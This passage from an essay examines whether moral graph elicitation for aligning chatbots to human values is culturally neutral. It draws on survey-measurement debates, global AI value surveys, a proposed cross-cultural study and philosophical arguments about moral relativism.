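An upgrade from obedience toward self-direction would look much like a rise on this index. Welzel thinks people emphasize emancipation more as their societies develop, and that countries differ because they have followed different economic and historical paths, not because the values mean different things in different places. If he is right, American readers' preferences might be an early version of what people elsewhere will come to think. But his theory relies on comparing countries' scores.

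José Alemán and Dwayne Woods challenged those comparisons in 2016, concluding that orientations in the World Values Survey are mostly not comparable "except among a small number of Western post-industrial societies". As Sokolov points out, their test of emancipative values covered only four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, three of them represented by a single country each. Sokolov tested all ten and found that the index lacked even configural invariance. In every zone, at least one item had a weak, negative or unclear connection with the trait it was supposed to measure. Only the items on choice were comparable across countries, and only under a method that allows small differences.

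Welzel and Ronald Inglehart rejected this kind of test in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016). They argued that the index describes societies rather than individual personalities, so its items can be closely related across countries even if they are only weakly related within one. They also thought researchers should judge an index by its external linkages, or its connections with things it ought to predict, such as how democratic a country is.

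Rudnev, the wisdom study's lead author, took the other side. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* (Rudnev, 2016), he answered "No" and mentioned that his attempt to test a related index had failed because the countries differed too much. Welzel replied on Rudnev's website, in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (Welzel, 2016), complaining that researchers who insist on internal coherence throw out measures with strong links to external variables.

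Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance?*, added a mathematical argument. When nearly everyone in a country gives the same answer to a question, little variation is left to correlate with other answers. For instance, suppose 95% of people say yes to one question and 50% to another. Even if everyone who says yes to the second also says yes to the first, the correlation can't exceed 0.23. In a country where both questions get 50%, it could reach 1. A test could therefore find a difference between these countries even if people in both understood the questions identically.

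Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, replied that existing versions of factor analysis for answers in a few ordered categories can deal with this problem. They added that external linkages can't replace an invariance test, because anyone who compares an index with democracy across countries has already assumed that its scores are comparable. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, stood by the mathematical argument, and Zhirkov and Welzel (2024), in *Rethinking Measurement Equivalence in Comparative Political Research*, took up the same question using items on sexual emancipation.

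Welzel's approach may be good enough for predicting which countries will become more democratic, but it is a poor fit for upgrade judgments, where the claim is that people agree that a change was a gain in wisdom. A national approval rate might correlate very closely with wealth or democracy and still measure how familiar people are with that kind of story. The mathematical argument does give good reason not to treat every failed invariance test as proof of a cultural difference, and to analyze yes-or-no answers with a method designed for them.

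### What fifteen readers can tell us

Even within the United States, the trial was too small to provide much evidence about single edges. An edge had at most 15 readers on average, and fewer if readers rejected any stories, because those stories also used up votes.

Suppose 11 of 15 readers approve a story. That is 73%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 89%, so we can't rule out that slightly less than half the country would approve. And if Americans were evenly split, a sample of 15 readers would still have a majority for yes half the time.

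A group that makes up a tenth of the population would cast one or two of the 15 votes on average, and about one time in five it would cast none. Muslims are roughly 1% of American adults, so a sample of 500 would include about five of them, who would cast 15 votes in the entire trial. The organizers could not tell from those votes whether American Muslims reject any particular edge.

Pooling votes helps answer broad questions, such as whether the upgrades have an overall direction. If the trial's 1,500 votes were independent, they would estimate the average approval rate across all stories to within about 2.5 percentage points.

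Recruiting ten times as many Americans would also narrow the interval. If 110 of 150 readers approved a story, it would run from 66% to 80%. But it would still estimate approval only among Americans, so it wouldn't show how many people in Lagos would approve.

### What recent global surveys asked

AI companies and research organizations have consulted people in many countries since the trial. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible chatbot responses to each of several sensitive questions. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. OpenAI then had a language model rank the same responses according to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time.

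The gaps mostly concerned political content, sexual content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left cultural divides for later research. Participants who rank a response first also may not think the value behind it is wiser. Someone might want a chatbot to stay neutral about abortion and still think that neutrality would be cowardly in a friend.

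In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used the same group to learn more about people's reasons. Participants rated criteria for a good response from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. After cleaning, the full dataset contained about 15,000 criteria for 986 questions. For each question, the researchers also made a short version with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria. They warn that this version often reflects "the biases of dominant perspectives" among the participants.

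One question was about the economic advantages of polygyny, in which a man has several wives, in rural Senegal. The full list of criteria includes Islamic context that explains why people there practice and accept it. Another criterion is that the chatbot should leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user wants it. The short version drops the Islamic context and keeps the criteria for a neutral tone, factual support, simple analogies and a mention of gender equality. These may well describe the best answer for most users, but a developer who trained a model only on the short version would never see the religious explanation, much as a developer using the moral graph would never see the devout participant's restriction to Christians.

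The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that promotes public participation in decisions about AI, reached more countries. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers how people use AI, how far they trust it and what they expect from it, based on seven rounds of questions to more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. The United Nations Development Programme surveyed people in 21 countries and 36 languages about AI's effects for its *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development*. Neither organization asked whether one value is wiser than another, but the UN survey shows that translation on this scale is feasible.

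The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports the most relevant result, from the eighth Global Dialogue. When 1,041 people in 64 countries chose between a future with guaranteed jobs and one with a guaranteed income, 52% chose jobs and 39% chose income. Jobs led in every region with a substantial sample, though only narrowly in North America. People disagreed much more about the reasons. Only 10% of Buddhist participants agreed that a guaranteed income would breed laziness, corruption and decadence, compared with 75% of participants in Indonesia.

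These participants often agreed on the policy for different reasons, which is nearly the reverse of the Meaning Alignment Institute's picture of shared values beneath policy disagreements. The comparison is loose, since a claim about laziness is partly a prediction and not a value in the Institute's sense. The groups may also have been small, because the survey averaged about 16 people per country. The participants came from Prolific, two thirds were under 35, and the Collective Intelligence Project says the survey is not nationally representative. Still, this finding is a good reason to ask readers in a foreign trial why they approved a move, as well as whether they did.

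### Designing the missing study

A fair test could start with the United States, Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. The sample from each country should include two groups large enough to analyze separately, such as Muslims and Christians in Nigeria, rural and urban residents in China, citizens and foreign residents in the Emirates, and religious and secular Americans. Half of each group should have a university education, because class mattered so much in Haidt's study of Brazil and Philadelphia.

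Local interviewers would collect the values in whatever language the participant prefers. They should accept "because God commands it" as a possible final reason, and let people describe what a family or village pays attention to, as well as what an individual does. The study could also give some participants the original chatbot instead. Comparing the two sets of cards would show how much the choice of interviewer changes them. This matters because Vicario and colleagues found that even a multilingual model's moral judgments match those of WEIRD countries best.

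The researchers would then choose 20 pairs of cards, five from each country, and keep the context the same for all readers. Critics of the method should pick some of the pairs, since an organizer who wants agreement could easily select values nobody disputes. For every pair, an author from each country would write one story in each direction, if possible with someone who has made that move, for a total of 160 stories. If nobody in a country can find a person who made a particular move, the researchers should report that too.

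Everyone would read stories from all four countries. If Nigerian readers approved a move only when a Nigerian had written about it, the problem would probably be the storytelling, not the values.

Translation needs several checks. Rudnev and colleagues had their questions translated and then translated back, and their specialists discussed difficult terms. The English word "understanding", for example, can mean either comprehension or empathy, and other languages may use a different word for each. Researchers should check "wiser" just as carefully. They could also randomly assign bilingual readers to one language or the other and see whether their answers change.

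Researchers could also ask readers to write down the moral of a story before judging it. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) collected morals that people had written in 14 combinations of language and culture, and compared them with morals from language models. In a study of upgrades, the written morals would show whether readers who disagreed about a father in a story had understood him in the same way.

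A few extra stories should describe changes that nearly everyone is likely to judge alike, such as a cruel man learning to be kind. If one group doesn't prefer that story to its reverse, the researchers should first suspect the translation. But they shouldn't simply throw out the group's answers, since a relativist could fairly complain that they had excluded evidence for relativism.

To analyze the votes, researchers could use a logistic model, which keeps predicted approval between 0 and 100%. For a reader in group g who judges story s about edge e:

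log[p / (1 − p)] = α(g) + d × [β(e) + δ(e,g)] + u(s)

- p is the probability that the reader says yes.
- α(g) is the group's general readiness to say yes to any story.
- d is 1 if the story follows the edge and −1 if it goes the other way.
- β(e) is the average preference for the move across all groups.
- δ(e,g) is the group's own shift on that edge. For each edge, the shifts add up to zero.
- u(s) is how persuasive the particular story is.

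The shifts are what the argument about culture is about. Suppose there are only two groups, the average preference for a move is 1, and the stories are equally persuasive:

| Invented example | General readiness, α | Group's shift, δ | Approve the move | Approve the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | +0.5 | 82% | 18% |
| Group B | 1 | −0.5 | 82% | 62% |

Group B has a much weaker preference for the move but says yes to most things, so researchers who told the story in only one direction would conclude that the groups agree perfectly. They could also wrongly conclude that two groups disagree when both have the same preference but one approves more often out of politeness.

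With 160 readers for each direction of each pair, enough to tell 70% approval from 55%, the 20 pairs would take 6,400 readings per group. If each person read eight stories, each group would need 800 people. All eight groups would need 6,400, about as many as answered the Global Dialogues in 2025. The extra stories about cruelty and kindness would add a little to this total. The study would be expensive because people without reliable internet access would need in-person interviews, but a large AI company could afford it.

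### Results that would settle something

The researchers should decide what would count as neutral before collecting any votes. They might require every group to prefer the same direction on at least 18 of the 20 pairs, with no region consistently outvoted on the remaining pairs. They would also need intervals narrow enough to rule out shifts that could reverse the preferred direction on a pair, because a small study that found no differences would be weak evidence of neutrality.

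If the groups met that standard, the charge of cultural particularity would be much weaker, at least for those kinds of values. Some groups might still feel more strongly than others, but this wouldn't change a graph that uses a majority rule, as long as every group's majority was on the same side.

The judgments would not be culturally neutral if the shifts followed a cultural pattern. To check, coders who hadn't seen the votes could sort the cards by Shweder's three ethics of autonomy, community and divinity. Suppose Americans preferred moves from community or divinity to autonomy, while most Nigerian and Chinese readers preferred the reverse. If this difference held regardless of who wrote the stories, and among readers who had described the same moral, it would be very hard to attribute it to translation. The American graph would then be a poor guide to what people in those countries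 consider wise, and a company that used it there would be exporting an American preference.

The split might also be between education levels within each country. If graduates in Lagos, Shanghai, Dubai and Chicago agreed with one another and disagreed with their less educated neighbors, critics would be right that the upgrades favor one group's picture of wisdom but wrong to call it Western.

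## Whether tying upgrades to contexts answers the relativist

If a foreign trial found opposite majorities in two countries, a defender of the moral graph could reply that the results don't contradict each other, because each edge applies to only one context. The same graph can have an arrow from value A to value B in one context and from B to A in another.

Klingefjord and colleagues think differences in context explain a lot of disagreement about values. One person lives in a city and another in a small town, or one is single and another has a family of twelve, so different values serve them well. They also hope an AI will be less likely to push a value too far if that value applies only in a limited context.

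*Full-Stack Alignment*, the December 2025 paper by Edelman and colleagues, puts the moral graph into a larger program. They argue that AI systems, companies and governments all need a better way to represent what people care about. A ranking of preferences can show that someone put work ahead of family, but not whether she did so from ambition or under pressure. A written principle such as "be helpful" doesn't tell an AI whether to give a student the answers to a take-home exam. Their answer is the grammar of values, which is meant to fix a value's form and leave its content open. They describe four ways to do this:

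- restrict what a value can be about, for example by excluding purely instrumental aims
- require a connection with situations people have faced or practices they accept
- check for some basic fitness, such as helping people with different interests live together
- require a new value to be a demonstrable improvement on an older one

Moral graph elicitation is the program's main worked example. If the program succeeds, designers won't have to choose between an American and a Nigerian idea of the good life, because people will supply the values themselves. Whether tying upgrades to contexts can spare designers that choice depends on the kind of disagreement they encounter.

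### What relativists claim

Gilbert Harman (1978), in *What is Moral Relativism?*, separates three claims and defends a version of each. The first is that different people can be subject to different ultimate moral demands. The second is that moral judgments implicitly refer to a person, a group or a set of standards. The third is that two people who really disagree about the same case can both be right.

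His definition of the claim about demands is the most useful one here. It says that there can be two people, P and Q, and a moral demand D, such that:

1. P is subject to D.
2. Q is not subject to D.
3. Q is subject to some moral demands.
4. No other moral demand applies to both of them and explains the difference between them, given their situations.

Condition 4 excludes many differences that people call relativism. Jack ought to drive on the left in England and Mary on the right in France, but both follow the principle that people should drive on the side that law and custom require. Harman says the same can be true of customs about property, politeness and family responsibility. Most universalists would agree.

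A universalist may object that there must be some reason why P is subject to the demand and Q isn't, and that this reason will be a principle covering both. Harman replies that the reason needn't be a moral principle. People start out with different commitments, so it may be rational for P but not Q to accept the demand, and there may be no deeper explanation for the difference.

J. David Velleman (2015), in *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, compares "wrong" to "tall". A man might be tall among the Mbuti but not among the Kikuyu, so we can't say whether he is tall without naming a comparison group. Velleman thinks "wrong" likewise means wrong for the members of some community. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that an Aristotelian could still believe in universally correct answers that are sensitive to context, even if some communities can't be brought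 to see them.

David Wong's *Moral Relativism and Pluralism* (2023) defends a more limited relativism. Wong compares traditions that put relationships and community first with traditions that emphasize personal autonomy and rights, and concludes that more than one morality is true. But he doesn't accept every morality, because he thinks a morality has to help people cooperate and keep their own motives coherent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), he thinks the true moralities often share values but rank them differently.

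The encyclopedia uses polygamy to explain the difference between circumstances and standards. Someone who says that polygamy is right where it has good consequences and wrong where it has bad ones isn't a relativist, since both statements could be true for everybody. A relativist would say that polygamy can be right by one society's fundamental values and wrong by another's, even if the circumstances are the same.

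We can write an edge as W(A, B, c), meaning that B is wiser than A in context c. A relativist would write W(A, B, c, s), where s is the standard by which B is wiser. Contexts can resolve disagreements that come from differences in c, but an edge does not include s.

Klingefjord and colleagues define wisdom relative to a person, by saying what it means for someone to consider one value wiser than another in a context. The majority vote then combines many people's judgments into one arrow that doesn't record who made them. Edelman and colleagues similarly describe an improvement as one that the person who holds the value, or the moral community, can recognize. That leaves open which community's view counts when two of them disagree.

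### A job offer and an aging mother

The following example is invented. A woman tells a chatbot that she has an excellent job offer in a city six hours away and her widowed mother is getting frail. The graph contains two relevant cards. "Being There" is about looking for moments when a parent needs a familiar face, small changes that only someone nearby would notice, and chances to return the care one received. "Making Your Own Life" is about looking for work that uses one's abilities fully, chances that won't come again, and signs that guilt is making the decision.

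Readers in two societies, Norda and Sela, judge stories in which a character moves to "Being There" and stories in which a character makes the opposite move. "Stay" is the share of readers who say the character became wiser in the first kind of story, and "go" is the share who say so in the second.

| Context (all figures invented) | Norda: stay | Norda: go | Sela: stay | Sela: go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
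| A job offer conflicts with a parent's needs | 30% | 75% | 75% | 30% |
| The same, and nobody else can look after her | 72% | 35% | 85% | 15% |
| The same, but paid carers look after her well | 20% | 82% | 66% | 34% |

With the vague context in the top row, the result depends on whom the organizers recruit. If half the readers come from each society, 52.5% approve each move, and the graph has arrows in both directions. If 60% come from Norda, 57% approve going and 48% approve staying, so going counts as wiser on the graph.

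A more precise context removes part of the disagreement. Most old people in Norda have home nurses, so readers there assumed someone would look after the mother, while readers in Sela assumed nobody would. Once the context includes the fact that she has no other help, majorities in both societies favor staying. Klingefjord and colleagues are right about this kind of conflict, which may be common.

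The bottom row is harder for them, because the majorities still disagree when the mother has good care. Even this doesn't establish relativism. People in Sela may believe that old people decline faster without their children, whatever the carers do, which is a factual question. Or a mother in Sela may be humiliated in front of her neighbors if her daughter leaves, while a mother in Norda would boast about the job. Both societies could then accept that children shouldn't humiliate their parents, and differ only in what humiliates a parent, as England and France differ in which side of the road they drive on.

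Researchers could check by asking readers in Sela about a woman in Norda whose mother and neighbors want her to go. If they say she would be wise to take the job, the difference was mostly one of custom. If they say she too should stay, they disagree with readers in Norda about the same woman. A universalist will say that one side is mistaken, and a relativist that each is right by its own standard. The vote can't show which of them is right, although the readers in Sela evidently think their answer holds everywhere.

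### Adding culture to the context

The simplest fix is to split the context in two, one for societies that expect adult children to live near their parents and one for societies that don't. Each majority then keeps its own arrow. The chatbot can give advice that makes sense where the user lives, and nobody in Sela has to accept Norda's idea of wisdom.

But the new label leaves open whether culture is a circumstance or a standard. A universalist can accept it because it tells the chatbot what will hurt the mother, and a relativist can accept it because she thinks Sela's majority determines what is right there. The chatbot would behave the same way toward most users under either reading, but not toward a dissident. If the woman lives in Sela and thinks its expectations are unfair to daughters, a chatbot that treats custom as one circumstance among others can take her argument seriously, while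 one that treats the majority's view as the standard has to tell her she is wrong.

This repair would also expose moral graphs to a criticism Edelman and colleagues make of preference models. They object that these models treat the abolition of slavery as an arbitrary change of taste, when more general moral principles supported it. If every edge applied only to societies that already accept it, a moral graph would have one edge for slaveholding societies and another for the rest, so it couldn't represent abolition as progress either.

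Someone also has to decide who votes. If only people in Sela judge the edges for Sela, there are two separate graphs. If everyone votes, readers in Norda have to judge how people in Sela should live, and many may simply defer to local custom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports evidence that people are more likely to think only one side of a moral disagreement can be right when both sides share a culture. Naming a foreign culture in the context could therefore change what voters mean by a yes vote.

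Contexts would multiply quickly. Four countries, two religions and two levels of education make 16 versions of every context. The American trial had at most 15 readings per edge on average, so each version would have had less than one. The builders could recruit more people, but they could always add another division, such as generation or region. In the end each group, or each user, would have a separate graph. Klingefjord and colleagues accept "fracturing into separate personalized models" as one response to conflicts that nothing else resolves. If it became the usual response, little would remain of a target that a whole population had agreed on.

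Many users don't fit a single label. Suppose the woman's parents moved from Sela to Norda before she was born. Software that guesses her culture from her name or language will sometimes insult her, and if it asks, she may truthfully answer "both". Harman allows for someone who accepts two moralities that conflict in a particular case, such as Antigone, who in Sophocles's play owes her dead brother a burial that the king has forbidden. Harman says that conflicting judgments about such a person can both be true, each in relation to one of her moralities. That may describe the woman's position accurately, but it doesn't settle which card the chatbot should follow.

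The wording of the labels also matters, and in the trial a language model wrote them. Klingefjord and colleagues also show a sample conversation in which GPT-4 describes the context at each step and matches it to the labels in the graph. The model can therefore influence both which contexts exist and which one applies to a user.

Velleman's argument that the members of a community construct a shared taxonomy of actions is a reason to take this seriously. "When a job offer conflicts with a parent's needs" presents the job and the parent as equal claims. Someone in Sela might have written "when a parent has grown old", and mentioned the job only as a temptation. Each label makes one card look like the natural starting point. The builders could have people in both societies write labels before anyone votes, then test each pair of cards under both sets. If the majority changes with the label,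 the label is partly determining the result.

### Leaving the edge out

The builders could instead leave out any edge on which the societies disagree, as they did with a few unresolved conflicts in the American trial. Klingefjord and colleagues describe a graph with such gaps as pluralistic, because it leaves the model some discretion. Leaving out an edge is more honest than drawing one that half the participants reject, and it avoids sorting users by culture.

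However, the woman still needs an answer. If the graph offers no guidance, the chatbot will rely on its earlier training, and the studies of language models' moral judgments suggest that its answer will often be closer to Western opinion.

The ranking may put one card above the other even without the edge. Suppose the context has a third card, about proving yourself to other people, and readers in both societies agree that "Making Your Own Life" is wiser than this card. PageRank with the usual settings then gives "Making Your Own Life" 48% of the score and the other two cards 26% each. "Making Your Own Life" comes first because readers judged it wiser than the third card, although nobody has settled whether it is wiser than "Being There". To leave that question open, the builders would have to record the dispute in the graph and prevent the ranking from ordering those two cards.

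A chatbot with information about the dispute could tell the woman that thoughtful people disagree, explain how each side sees the issue, and help her think about her own mother. Wong would probably approve, because according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks any adequate morality must include what he calls accommodation, which involves keeping peaceful relationships with people we disagree with and trying to learn from them.

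A universalist would worry about giving every society a veto. If opposition from one country is enough to remove an edge, a country where most people approve of beating disobedient wives could remove the edge against that practice. Removing disputed edges also makes agreement look greater than it is, because the organizer can truthfully say that both societies accept everything that remains. An organizer who claims consensus should therefore also state how many edges were dropped and what they were about.

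### Finding a balancing value

Readers in Norda and Sela might both prefer a third card, "Still Her Child." It could direct attention to what the mother hopes for from this daughter in particular, which of her needs other people can meet, and how the two could share daily life wherever the daughter lives. It might lead to a solution neither side had considered, such as asking the mother whether she wants to move too.

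Only this repair could give a relativist evidence against her view. If people in both societies came to accept the card by their own standards, and then agreed about what the woman should do, argument would have changed minds on both sides. Wong's theory also gives some reason for hope, since societies that share values but rank them differently have more common ground to argue from than societies that share none.

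Readers in the two societies might agree only on the wording. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 80% of readers in each society approve the moves to "Still Her Child". The researchers then ask what someone with that value should do if paid carers look after the mother well. In Norda, 75% say she should take the job and call every evening, while in Sela, 70% say she should stay. Chang's larger value is supposed to determine how much each consideration counts, but "Still Her Child" evidently doesn't.

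The format makes this problem hard to notice, because a card lists what to pay attention to but not how much each item matters. Two people can agree on every line and still give opposite advice. If Wong is right that moralities often differ in their priorities, a balancing card could hide many real disagreements. Readers should therefore judge a few specific cases as well as the card.

A card's details can also favor one side. For example, asking which needs can be met by other people assumes that anyone competent could meet them. Many readers in Sela may think that a mother's own child should care for her, and that a nurse who does the same tasks isn't giving her the same thing.

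Sometimes there will be no balancing value, for example if the job starts on Monday and the mother refuses to move. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot answer questions that are fundamentally about who wins and who loses.

### Can the form be neutral?

All three repairs assume that people in Norda and Sela could put their values on cards. They could for the job offer, since "Being There" fits the format as easily as "Making Your Own Life". Edelman and colleagues can therefore fairly say that the format doesn't decide between family and career.

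Commands, roles and exclusive truth claims are harder to fit into a definition of values as what an individual attends to in personal choices.

A command can meet Klingefjord and colleagues' definition, which requires only that someone attend to something, such as what God has forbidden, and consider doing so part of living well. In the interviews, commands tend to become other considerations, such as trusted mentors or a personal relationship with faith, but the card format would also allow a card that began with "what Scripture forbids".

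The definition of "wiser" causes a deeper problem for commands. It lets value B replace value A if B captures what was really important about A. If the important thing about a command is who gave it, no value that leaves out the commander can replace it. A majority might still vote for such a replacement, but believers would have good reason to deny that it was wiser by that definition.

The 2025 paper's view of roles is much closer to the communitarians' than critics of the trial might expect. Edelman and colleagues object to modeling people as individuals who maximize their own preferences. They point out that people often ask what is appropriate for someone in their role, or what would happen if everyone acted as they do. They add that in some places bowing is what showing respect consists of, not merely a means of producing respect. A daughter in Sela could say the same about living near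 her mother.

They answer the charge of individualism by saying that values cards are only one part of the grammar, and that norms and roles need representations of their own. They discuss research on AI systems that learn norms by watching how groups behave or by reasoning about which rules everyone could accept. This answer is reasonable, but so far it is mostly a plan. They describe such models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations, and ask whether methods like moral graph elicitation can scale to larger and more diverse populations. A developer who trained a chatbot on the existing graph would have values cards but no separate representations of norms and roles.

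Some of the proposed tests for norms also favor particular moral views. One test is whether a norm helps people cooperate, and another is whether anyone could reasonably reject it. A Muslim who fasts during Ramadan may agree that fasting brings people together, but she is unlikely to accept that as the test of whether she should fast.

Exclusive truth claims fit the format worst, because "Christianity is true and other religions are false" is a belief about the world, not something to look for when making a choice. Edelman and colleagues could reasonably say that a model of values doesn't need to include theology, just as it doesn't need to include medicine. But such a belief can determine what the value is, as it did for the participant who refused to extend her card to other religions. If the format leaves out that belief, it can't distinguish her value from one that applies to other religions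 too.

Edelman and colleagues' best defense is that every alternative makes assumptions too. A researcher who asks about preferences has to choose which comparisons to offer, and that choice depends on ideas about what matters. They think researchers should admit this instead of "maintaining the fiction that preferences are theory-neutral". They also say they are taking a position on how values are structured, not adopting a moral theory such as utilitarianism.

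This is a good argument against anyone who recommends a plain opinion poll as the neutral option, but it also applies to the paper's own method. A grammar can make some things easier to say than others without forbidding anything. Korean speakers have to choose a level of politeness toward the listener in nearly every sentence, while English speakers can show the same respect but can easily leave it out. Similarly, a values card has room to mention the person to whom a duty is owed, but the format doesn't require it.
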